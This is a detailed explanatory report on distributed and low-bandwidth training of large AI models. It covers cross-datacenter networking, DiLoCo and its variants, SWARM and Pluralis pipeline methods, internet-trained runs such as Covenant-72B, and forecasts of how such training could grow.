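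OpenAI has trained several models with a new network protocol that it uses at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, but it does not claim to have run one job across both. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes how the protocol works within a cluster, where it spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and avoids a broken one within microseconds.

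Google Cloud's latest statement says that its Virgo network and newest training chips can connect 134,000 chips in one data center and more than a million across multiple sites, but it does not name a model trained at that scale. On November 20, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* (Shilov, 2026) still described networking across regions as a goal for Google, Cisco and Marvell.

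OpenAI or Google could have trained a leading model across distant regions without disclosing it, since neither has published the distances between its sites. Meta is less likely to have done so, because its engineers have described their training network in detail and in May 2026 still wrote of expansion across regions as the next step.

### China's test network

In December 2025, several news outlets reported that China had joined computing centers in 40 cities into something like a single supercomputer. The system is the Future Network Test Facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI) in English. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) attributes the often-quoted figure of 98 percent efficiency to the project's director, Liu Yunjie, in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. The claim is hard to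 assess without details of the model and the number of chips.

The best English account is China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), which the Chinese Academy of Engineering republished. It describes a facility for testing new kinds of networks with over 55,000 kilometers of fiber. In one demonstration, 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou reached a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours. That is an average of 100 gigabits per second, one 60,000th of the speed of each link in Epoch AI's design.

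Liu also said that CENI would allow a model with around 100 billion parameters to complete each training round in about 16 seconds. Sending the 200 gigabytes of gradients for such a model at 100 gigabits per second takes exactly 16 seconds, so his figure may be a calculated transfer time rather than a measurement from a training run. CENI may well have faster links than the one in the telescope demonstration, but nothing published so far shows that it has been used to train a leading model.

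### One operator, large sites, few routes

The 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would still have a single operator, and they would be easy to find. Epoch AI's searches tend to miss data centers that draw less than 100 megawatts, but the smallest of these sites would draw about 300. Each would also stand beside a power plant that appears in public federal records.

Splitting the same run among much smaller sites would be difficult, because every site has to exchange the full 1.15 petabits however few chips it has. One rack can send 28.8 terabits per second, by Epoch AI's figures. Filling two 6-petabit-per-second links, one to each neighbor, would take about 420 racks, which draw roughly 80 megawatts. Separate network equipment to add up the gradients could halve the number of racks, and newer racks have faster connections. Still, an operator that wanted hundreds of inconspicuous sites would be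 better off with methods that synchronize rarely.

The run also depends on particular fiber routes. Patel and colleagues note that long-distance fiber generally follows roads, railways and power lines, and that companies lay hundreds or thousands of strands in one trench because digging is the main expense. One accident can therefore cut them all. Some connections have very little spare fiber. In October 2026, the company WhiteFibre began selling a cluster that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart with 12 strands from a single supplier, according to Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026).

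A fiber ring gives some protection, because data can still travel the other way around after one cut. Two cuts in different places would split the sites into two groups and stop synchronous training at all of them. With data parallelism, each group would still have a complete copy of the model, so the operator could continue training more slowly with one group.

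## How does low-bandwidth training work, and how much does it lose?

In low-bandwidth training, machines exchange updates less often and compress what they send. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek v3 with plain data parallelism over home connections of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years if the machines sent 32 bits for each of the model's 671 billion gradients. To finish in three months, they would have to cut the traffic about 20,000-fold.

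DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) methods can cut the communication needed for training by a factor of several hundred to several thousand. However, the same amount of compute usually produces a slightly worse model, and the drop in quality grows with the number of model copies that train separately.

### Local steps and the outer optimizer

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo in 2023. It adapts ideas from federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays on many separate devices.

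In DiLoCo, each copy of the model, or replica, trains alone for many steps instead of combining gradients with the others after every batch. A replica can be a single machine or a whole campus, and inside it the operator can still use tensor parallelism and any other method that needs a fast network. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe one round with M replicas and H local steps:

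1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights, θ_old.
2. Replica m takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, usually with an optimizer called AdamW, and arrives at its own weights, θ_m.
3. It subtracts these from the shared weights to get its outer gradient: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
4. The replicas average their outer gradients: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + ... + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights: θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ). Every replica copies θ_new and begins the next round.

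Suppose that one of the shared weights is 1.00 and that four replicas have moved it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92 by the end of the round. Their outer gradients are 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08, with an average of 0.09. Subtracting 0.09 from 1.00 gives 0.91, which is simply the average of the four new values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer does a little more than average, because it has momentum:

v_new = 0.9 × v_old + Δ

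θ_new = θ_old − η × (0.9 × v_new + Δ)

Here v is a running total of earlier outer gradients, and η is the outer learning rate, which sets the step size. Momentum moves the weights farther in directions that stay consistent from round to round, and Douillard and colleagues found that it produced a much better model than plain averaging. There is little theory behind this. Charles and colleagues point out that Δ, a difference between two sets of weights, is generally not the gradient of any function.

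Exchanging data once every 500 steps, rather than at every step, cuts total traffic 500-fold. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments exchanged data this rarely with only a small loss in performance.

### Fragments and compression

Plain DiLoCo lowers the total traffic but not the peak. At the end of each round, the whole update has to cross the connection at once while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, spreads the load by dividing the weights into fragments and synchronizing each at a different time. The replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit and insert the combined version a few steps later. Google's latest tests used 24 fragments and 24 local steps, so one fragment leaves at every step. If each fragment has two steps to make the round trip, the chips never have to wait. INTELLECT-1 had no such overlap and stopped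 for seven minutes after every 38 minutes of calculation.

Each round of DiLoCo still moves an update as large as the model, which can be too much even for links between data centers, as *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo* notes. Developers shrink the update in two ways. Quantization stores each value with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32. Sparsification sends only some values, either the largest ones ("top-k") or a random selection, though the sender must also transmit which weights they belong to.

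Both methods throw information away. Error feedback recovers part of it by storing what the sender left out and adding it to the next update:

sent = compress(Δ + e_old)

e_new = (Δ + e_old) − sent

If a weight needs to change by 0.3 every round but the compressed format can only express whole numbers, simple rounding would always send zero. Error feedback adds up the unsent remainders, which reach 0.6 after two rounds and are sent as 1. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues) combines top-k sparsification and error feedback with DiLoCo.

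Compressing model updates to 4 bits per value seems to work well enough, but compressing them further probably does not. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's team compressed the updates of a 2-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4, and the loss (the error in predicting unseen text) rose by 0.09 percent. The average score on image tasks fell from 36.6 to 34.4, while text scores barely changed. The loss rose by 32 percent at 2 bits and by 83 percent at 1 bit.

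*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) reports better results with 1 bit, on a 70-million-parameter language model trained over a simulated fiber link. But that test covered only early training, and a much smaller network trained to completion needed 5 bits. Reddy also found that the few bits that encode scale factors have to arrive intact. Quantized formats usually store one scale factor for a block of values, and an error rate of one in a million in those factors was enough to ruin a run.

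### The 5,000-year run, reworked

Applying 500 local steps and 4-bit values to the opening example gives a much shorter run:

| Method | Exchanges | Time per exchange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 32 bits | 235,000 | 8.3 days | 5,300 years |
| Every 500 steps, 32 bits | 470 | 8.3 days | 11 years |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 470 | 25 hours | 16 months |

Sending only a quarter of the values would bring the total to about four months, plus the time to transmit their positions.

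Sixteen months is only a rough lower bound, because it counts only transmission time. Charles and colleagues assume that one training step of DeepSeek v3 takes 20 seconds. At that rate 500 steps take less than three hours, so the chips would spend nine tenths of their time waiting for a 25-hour exchange. For the exchange to finish while the chips compute another 500 steps, each replica would need a connection of about 540 megabits per second.

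A home computer also wouldn't have room for the model, because the weights alone take up 1.3 terabytes and training needs several times as much. Participants could split the model between them, but they would then have to exchange other data at every step.

It is also unclear whether a 671-billion-parameter model would tolerate 500 local steps. Charles and colleagues used 30 steps in their main experiments and tried up to 300. They found that less frequent synchronization did less harm to larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite. Going to 1,000 steps made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. In one comparison, DiLoCo's perplexity, a measure of error in which lower is better, rose from 18.7 with 100 local steps to 22.7 with 500 and 28.2 with 1,000. The two studies differ in their data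 and in the longest interval they tried, so both could be right within the ranges they tested. But the second suggests that 500 steps would be risky for a 671-billion-parameter model.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo, as in other data parallelism, one broken replica soon stops the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, avoids this because its replicas, called learners, never wait for each other. Training continues even though the learners' weights differ slightly at any moment.

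A central synchronizer, or "syncer", holds the shared weights. It runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since its last update. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects that fragment from the learners, combines the copies, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back. A learner that has fallen behind continues from the new version when it arrives.

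The syncer does not need every learner for this. It goes ahead once a minimum quorum of K learners has reported, and in most of Google's tests K was 1. However, with such a low quorum the syncer would often combine the work of only one learner, so it also waits for a short grace window. The length of the window depends on how much time is left before the result is due:

spare time = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

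Here τ is the number of steps the learners can take while a fragment is in transit; Google used two in its tests. The syncer waits for at most a set fraction of the spare time, so the wait never delays the chips.

Learners that have done more work count for more in the average:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose three learners were each meant to process 24 units of text in 24 steps. The first did, so its weight is 24 × 1 = 24. The second ran at half speed and finished 12 units in 12 steps, so its weight is 12 × 1 = 12. The third lost half of its chips and processed 12 units in 24 steps, so its weight is 12 × 0.5 = 6. The third counts for less than the second because its steps used smaller batches and so were less accurate.

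Decoupled DiLoCo tested the quorum and the grace window by training a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners with two generations of Google chips. The slowest chips were 18 percent slower than the fastest. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84 percent. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100 percent, but the average score on image tasks dropped from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 percent.

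The team also changed the syncer to average the lengths and directions of the learners' outer gradients separately. These gradients point in almost unrelated directions, so their plain average is shorter than any one of them by a factor of about the square root of the number of learners. Separate averaging avoids this shrinkage. With 16 learners, it raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

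A learner that has been away for a long time has to copy the current weights and optimizer state from another learner, which is about three times as much data as the weights alone. The copy can run in the background while the others train. If it is spread over 24 local steps, no learner has to wait, provided the connection can carry an extra eighth of the model per step.

### A million simulated chips

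Google tested the system's resilience by simulating failures at a rate of one per chip per year. At that rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. The experiments used only on the order of a thousand real chips. When a simulated chip failed, the software reduced the batch size of the real run to match.

The table gives goodput for three kinds of training. When a chip breaks, "inelastic" training stops until someone repairs or replaces it. "Elastic" training pauses briefly, drops the affected group of chips and continues with the others.

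| Simulated chips | Inelastic | Elastic | Decoupled, 2 learners | Decoupled, 8 learners | Decoupled, 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 54% | 80% | 86% |

With eight learners, Decoupled DiLoCo does about 1.5 times as much useful work as elastic training, at 88 percent against 58 percent. Elastic training is the fair baseline because Google already used it for Gemini 2.5. A chart in Douillard's announcement instead compares the 88 percent with 27 percent for conventional, inelastic training, which makes Decoupled DiLoCo look more than three times as productive.

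In the results, a run with M learners has about the same goodput as an elastic run with M times fewer chips. For example, eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total have about the same goodput as one elastic cluster of 150,000. A failure interrupts only one learner, so goodput depends on how often each learner fails.

The advantage also depends on the failure rate, which Google's team chose arbitrarily. Meta's reported rate for Muse Wonder works out to about one interruption per chip every five years. If Meta's interruptions are comparable to Google's simulated failures, a real cluster of 1.2 million chips would behave more like a simulated one of about 220,000. Elastic goodput would then be between 80 and 88 percent, and eight learners would gain perhaps 10 to 15 percentage points over it instead of 30. The simulated failures were also random, unlike those an attacker would cause.

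Frequent chip failures did little harm to model quality. Google's team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens at the failure rate of a system with 1.2 million chips. The model averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.6 on image tasks with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 with elastic training.

The same design can use spare chips that are available only part of the time. In another test, Google's team started with four learners and at times added up to 12 more, keeping total computation fixed. Training time fell by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for conventional training with the same extra chips. When the team added fewer learners, conventional training took slightly longer than it did with no extra chips, because every change in the number of chips interrupted it.

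### Across four regions

Google tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the US Midwest, South, West and Great Plains. Each training step took about as long as it did with all eight learners in one data center, because each data exchange fitted within a single step, even at 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

Distance hardly slowed Decoupled DiLoCo, which is more informative than its reported speedup over conventional methods. Douillard writes that the system reached its result more than 20 times faster than those methods. That is true of data parallelism on the same links, but nobody would run data parallelism at a few gigabits per second. Google's team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", since a serious conventional run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

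A simulation estimated how much bandwidth eight data centers would need to keep their chips calculating 95 percent of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps. Data parallelism would need 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3, or 0.84 with 4-bit values.

### The loss with up to eight replicas

Charles and colleagues made the most careful measurements of how much DiLoCo reduces model quality. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using data parallelism and DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. They then used the results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The table compares DiLoCo's loss with that of data parallelism, and a positive number means the DiLoCo model was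 worse.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

DiLoCo with one replica involves no dispersal, and it beats data parallelism only because of the outer momentum.

Even these small percentages matter, because loss falls slowly as models grow. In these experiments, a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, had a loss only about 20 percent lower. According to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to data parallelism, making up for a 1 percent higher loss takes about 23 percent more compute. With eight replicas, making up for the higher loss would therefore take more than twice the compute at 35 million parameters, but only about 25 percent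 more at 2.4 billion.

Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all the DiLoCo results, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Going from one replica to eight raises the predicted loss by 2.4 percent. To offset that, a developer would need to train a model 1.28 times as large on 1.28 times as much data, which takes about 1.6 times the compute. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 times the compute. Both figures are averages over the model sizes tested, since the formula gives the same percentage increase for a small model as for a large one.

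The penalty for dispersed training clearly shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters, but it did not keep shrinking in the only test of larger models with more than two replicas. With four replicas, the gap with data parallelism was 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues had fitted a separate curve for each method and predicted from these that four replicas would be about 0.4 percent better than data parallelism at 10 billion. The two largest models used predicted settings, so tuning might have closed the gap. Still, there is no evidence yet that the penalty for four or more replicas disappears at large scale.

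Google's later tests with eight learners are consistent with a small loss. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on text tasks, against 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 on image tasks, against 56.2. At 5 billion, it was 2.1 points behind on image tasks. Longer training seems to help. A 2-billion-parameter model was slightly worse than its conventionally trained counterpart after 26 billion tokens and slightly better after 1.3 trillion. This matters because developers now train most models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Google's team also cites Acker and colleagues, whose version of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism, and concludes that implementation details matter.

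DiLoCo can shorten a training run, an advantage that comparisons at equal compute leave out. Its best batch size grows with the number of replicas and is about twice as large with eight replicas as with one. With larger batches, an operator can use more chips at once and finish the run in fewer steps.

### Beyond eight replicas

A network of many small sites would need far more than eight replicas. Epoch AI extrapolates from the penalty of 1.5 times the compute for every eightfold increase in nodes, and estimates that training across 10,000 nodes would take about six times the compute. The formula from Charles and colleagues gives about nine times.

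Newer experiments suggest that even nine may be too low for standard DiLoCo. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a 512-million-parameter model with up to 96 replicas. With eight replicas and AdamW, the loss was 1.7 percent higher than with data parallelism, the same gap Charles and colleagues found for a model of similar size. With 96 replicas, it was 12 percent higher, whereas the formula would predict about 5 percent.

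It would be natural to blame the local steps, during which the replicas drift apart. But most of the loss appeared even when the replicas synchronized after every step. With 64 replicas of a smaller model, the loss rose from 2.880 to 3.157 with one local step and to 3.208 with 30. (The one-step runs used plain averaging without momentum, so the two are not perfectly comparable.)

Belilovsky and colleagues trace the problem to the inner optimizer, AdamW, which rescales every gradient according to the size of recent gradients. In data parallelism, the replicas average their gradients before rescaling them, whereas in DiLoCo each replica rescales its own gradient before the averaging, which gives a different result. Each replica's gradients are also noisy because it sees only a small part of the batch.

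Some optimizers, such as SPlus and SOAP, handle the noise better by spreading it more evenly across directions, so that no single direction dominates the average. The table shows each optimizer's loss at 512 million parameters and, for 96 replicas, how much it differs from the same optimizer's loss with data parallelism.

| Inner optimizer | Data parallelism | 8 replicas | 96 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
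| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.958 (+12%) |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.787 (+7.7%) |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.676 (+4.4%) |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.663 (+2.1%) |

SPlus has the smallest penalty, partly because its single-campus result is weaker. A developer with one campus would choose SOAP, so the best result with 96 replicas should be compared with SOAP's single-campus result, and it is 3.9 percent worse. By the same rough conversion as before, that gap corresponds to a bit more than twice the compute.

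A better way of merging the updates can also help. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that every low-communication method it covers gets worse as the number of replicas grows from 1 to 128. It also reports that IsoLoCo, which evens out the strength of the combined update in different directions, loses less than DiLoCo. Google's team found that the same kind of merging did worse than simpler averaging in Decoupled DiLoCo. Their replicas merged a fragment at almost every step, so there may have been less to gain.

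Large models might tolerate many replicas better than these small ones did. Belilovsky and colleagues kept the total batch at 2 million tokens, so each of the 96 replicas got about 21,000 tokens per step. Leading models train with much larger batches, so each replica would get more text and produce less noisy gradients. In their results, the penalty for 64 replicas with AdamW fell from 11 percent at 178 million parameters to 9 percent at 512 million.

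### The distance to leading models

All these tests are tiny compared with the training runs of leading models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. By that rule, the 10-billion-parameter models of Charles and colleagues took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, took 3 × 10^22. Grok 4, a 2025 model, took roughly 17,000 times as much as the larger of these. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so the gap has probably passed 100,000-fold by now.

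Research published since April 2026 has tested more replicas, other optimizers and worse connections, but not larger models. The four studies from June to November discussed above trained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The Covenant model has 72 billion, but a single run cannot show how good a model the same compute would have produced in one place.

A company that can lay its own fiber has little reason to accept even a small penalty to save bandwidth. The 0.3 percent higher loss that Charles and colleagues measured with four replicas corresponds to about 6 percent more compute, or about $14 billion of buildings and racks in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. The fiber network for ordinary data parallelism would cost less than a third of that, even with expensive transponders. For such a company, the stronger argument for Decoupled DiLoCo is goodput, because a gain of 10 percentage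 points would more than offset the extra compute.

The method matters more to an operator that wants many small sites. In the 10-gigawatt design, only a site of about 80 megawatts or more can fill its fiber links. With 100 local steps and 4-bit values, the traffic on each link would fall from 6,000 terabits per second to about 0.6, which a single rack could supply. Memory would then set the minimum site size. A replica of the 72-trillion-parameter model would need 3,000 to 7,000 high-end chips, or roughly 8 to 20 megawatts, just to hold the weights and working data. The 10 gigawatts could be spread over 500 or more sites, each well below the size at which Epoch AI's satellite searches become unreliable. By Charles and colleagues' formula, such a run would need more than four times as much compute for the same result, and nobody has tried anything like it.

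## How large a model can be trained over the ordinary internet?

The largest model that a public project has finished training over the ordinary internet is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was announced in March 2026. Its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Much larger runs would probably be possible over slow connections, but the projects are short of chips and the money to pay for them.

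Every DiLoCo replica needs enough memory for the whole model, so synchronizing less often is not enough to let small machines take part. A participant in Covenant-72B needed eight B200 chips, which together rent for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, a report on a competing system. Gaming computers can take part only if several of them split one copy of the model, or if they only generate text for reinforcement learning.

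### Splitting the layers

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, worked out a form of pipeline parallelism for unreliable machines. SWARM assigns a group of machines, all holding the same layers, to each stage of the pipeline. Training then works as follows:

1. A coordinating program, called a trainer, picks one machine in the first stage and sends it a small portion of text.
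2. That machine runs the text through its layers. The results, called activations, go to a machine in the next stage, and so on to the last stage, which calculates the error.
3. Gradients travel back through the stages in reverse order.
4. Once a stage has processed enough text, its machines average their gradients and update their layers.

Trainers send more work to faster machines. If a machine stops responding, they ignore it for a few minutes and use another from the same stage, so training continues as long as every stage has at least one working machine. Machines can also move to a stage that has fallen behind. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using 32 hours of real arrivals and departures. With moves every five minutes, throughput averaged 96 percent of the best possible. Without moves, it averaged 83 percent and had fallen to 45 percent by the last hour.

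The SWARM paper also describes a four-week test on 400 low-power cloud chips that the provider could take back at any time. The model learned about as well as one trained conventionally on 128 much better chips.

Splitting a model sends activations across the network for every portion of text, which sounds hopeless on a home connection. But larger models need less bandwidth for the same amount of computation. Each token passes between stages as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, while the main calculations inside a layer use matrices with on the order of d × d numbers:

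data sent per token ∝ d

calculation per token in each layer ∝ d²

Doubling the width doubles the data but quadruples the calculation, so a chip of a given speed has twice as long to send each byte. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. They measured how much of the time chips stayed busy on connections of 500 megabits per second:

| Model width | No added delay | 100 ms round trip |
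|---|---|---|
| 768 (BERT base, a small 2018 model) | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288 (same as GPT-3) | 82% | 60% |

These tests used V100 chips, which were already old in 2023. A faster chip finishes its calculations sooner and needs more bandwidth to stay busy, so better hardware cancels part of the benefit of larger models. The law also doesn't help DiLoCo, whose traffic grows with the number of parameters.

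Pluralis Research, which develops training over the internet, has greatly reduced the traffic between stages. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters. The activations for about 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes and take about five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Sending them between all 32 layers would take about three minutes for a single forward pass.

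Pluralis's solution, which it calls Protocol Models or subspace networks, forces every layer to write its output in the same small set of directions. In its latest model, Pluralis-8B, each token is represented by 5,120 numbers, but the layers use only about 51 directions. A machine therefore sends about 51 coordinates, and the next machine reconstructs the full list exactly. In Snewin's example, this cuts the five seconds to 0.05. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way at 80 megabits per second learned as well as those trained in a data center at 100 gigabits per second.

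Pluralis-8B was the largest public test of splitting a model across home hardware. Contributors needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and most used gaming or workstation cards. *Agora* reports that the system processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a conventional H100 cluster. Chips in the contributors' stages were busy less than half the time, compared with more than 80 percent of the time in the first and last stages, which ran only on machines that Pluralis operated.

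Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000 a large group left at once, and the model's error rose but recovered within a few thousand steps. Overall, the error stayed slightly above that of a reference run in a data center. The reference model had the same restricted layers, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not of the restriction.

The Pluralis team expects larger models to be easier to train this way because of the square-cube law. But larger models also bring new difficulties. Adding stages lengthens the route each portion of text takes, and adding machines to a stage makes their weights drift further apart. Pluralis avoided adding machines to the last stage because it feared this drift, even though that stage was slowing down all the others.

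### Reinforcement learning on other people's machines

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute across machines than pretraining, and the startup Prime Intellect did this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts for the 32-billion-parameter model, while a smaller group updated its weights.

The method is asynchronous, so the generating machines may use weights that are two to five updates old and keep working while a new copy is on its way. INTELLECT-2 discarded all the attempts at a problem if they scored the same, because there is nothing to learn from them. This made the generating machines do an even larger share of the work, and they used four times as much compute as the machines that did the training.

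There were probably fewer owners than machines. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) names 18 contributors of compute in its acknowledgements, many by online handle, though the list may be incomplete.

INTELLECT-2 also started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training over the internet can improve a model like that, but somebody has to pretrain it first.

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster to train the larger successor, INTELLECT-3. Epoch AI thinks the run's success opens the way to larger dispersed runs, because the method was again asynchronous. But the run is at least as good evidence that developers who can get a cluster will use one. Similarly, Covenant AI pretrained its model over the internet but did the final fine-tuning separately.

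### The main pretraining runs

The table gives compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, except for Pluralis-8B, where the figure is Pluralis's own.

| Run | Date | Parameters | FLOP | Participants | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at a time, with eight H100s each | Below Llama 2 7B on seven tests, by 0.3 to 9 points |
| Node-0 (Pluralis) | 2025 | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | 303 | Error close to a data center run |
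| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only | Below Llama 2 7B on the same tests, by 3 to 18 points |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, about 17 at a time | Similar to Llama 2 70B |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 machines, about 60 at a time | Error slightly above a data center run |
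| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 2026 | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 rented A100 chips in five data centers | Stopped after two days |

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Meta's Llama 2 models by running the same tests on all of them. Covenant-72B answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while Llama 2 70B scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3.

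Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the best internet-trained model was nearly three years behind when it was released. But Covenant-72B used only a little over half as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Better training data may explain much of the difference.

Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but used the least compute. It processed only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, before its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped training to save money. At the speed Cruz reports, its 48 chips would have needed more than eight years to reach 20 tokens per parameter. Reaching that ratio in 100 days would take about 1,500 such chips. The company 0G advertises a larger figure, 107 billion parameters, for DiLoCoX, but describes it as a training framework and not a model.

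### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Leading models were growing about 5-fold a year and used roughly 1,000 times as much compute. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up after:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5)

A 1,000-fold gap would take 5.0 years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, internet training would catch up around 2031.

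The gap has widened since then. Covenant-72B, already in training when Epoch AI published its forecast, is still the largest known run by compute. It used only 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience 40B, whereas the old trend would have produced a 20-fold increase in a year.

The newest public figure for a leading model is Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, from July 2025. If training compute has grown 5-fold a year since then, the largest runs would now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is plausible, since Colossus 2 alone could perform 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed. The gap between leading runs and internet training would then be about 10,000-fold. Even if internet training returned to growing 20-fold a year, it would not catch up until 2033, and at last year's pace it would keep falling behind.

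Epoch AI also used two precedents to consider how large such networks could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take 100 days. The machines that secure Bitcoin cost about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of around a gigawatt, which would allow a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

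From these precedents, Epoch AI concluded that internet training could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that the current growth rate could last three to six years. Three to six years is too long, because at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Growth would therefore reach even the higher limit in late 2028, well before internet training caught up.

Epoch AI also seems to have made a mistake in its speed for Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B. At the 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second it gives, the training run would have taken six days. By Lidin and colleagues' numbers, the participants together processed about 200 million tokens every 21 minutes, which works out to 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Epoch AI's own ceilings fit this lower speed. Colossus 2, at 30 percent of its peak, is about 13,000 times as fast as the lower speed.

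About 4,000 H100-equivalents running at 30 percent of peak speed would match Folding@home at its brief height in 2020. Home computers are faster now, so a similar number of volunteers could provide more computing power.

*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) cites an estimate that Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, more than the IT power of all 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database. But mining machines are cheap for the power they draw, and they cannot train models. Replacing them with AI data centers with the same power would cost about $650 billion, at $38 billion per gigawatt. Bitcoin shows that a network of strangers can raise tens of billions of dollars for hardware, but a single large AI company spends more than that in a year.

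### Chips and money

Epoch AI calculates that INTELLECT-1's connections could have supported a model eight times as large if its developers had compressed the updates further, and double that size if the chips had also kept computing while exchanging updates. Together, these changes would allow a model with 160 billion parameters, trained with about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Covenant-72B has already tested part of this question. Its participants spent only 70 seconds exchanging data after every 20 minutes of calculation, even with upload speeds limited to 110 megabits per second. Low participation held the run back, and Covenant AI had to extend its training schedule to reach the planned number of tokens. On average, 24 participants submitted work in each round, and 17 of them had work that passed the checks and counted.

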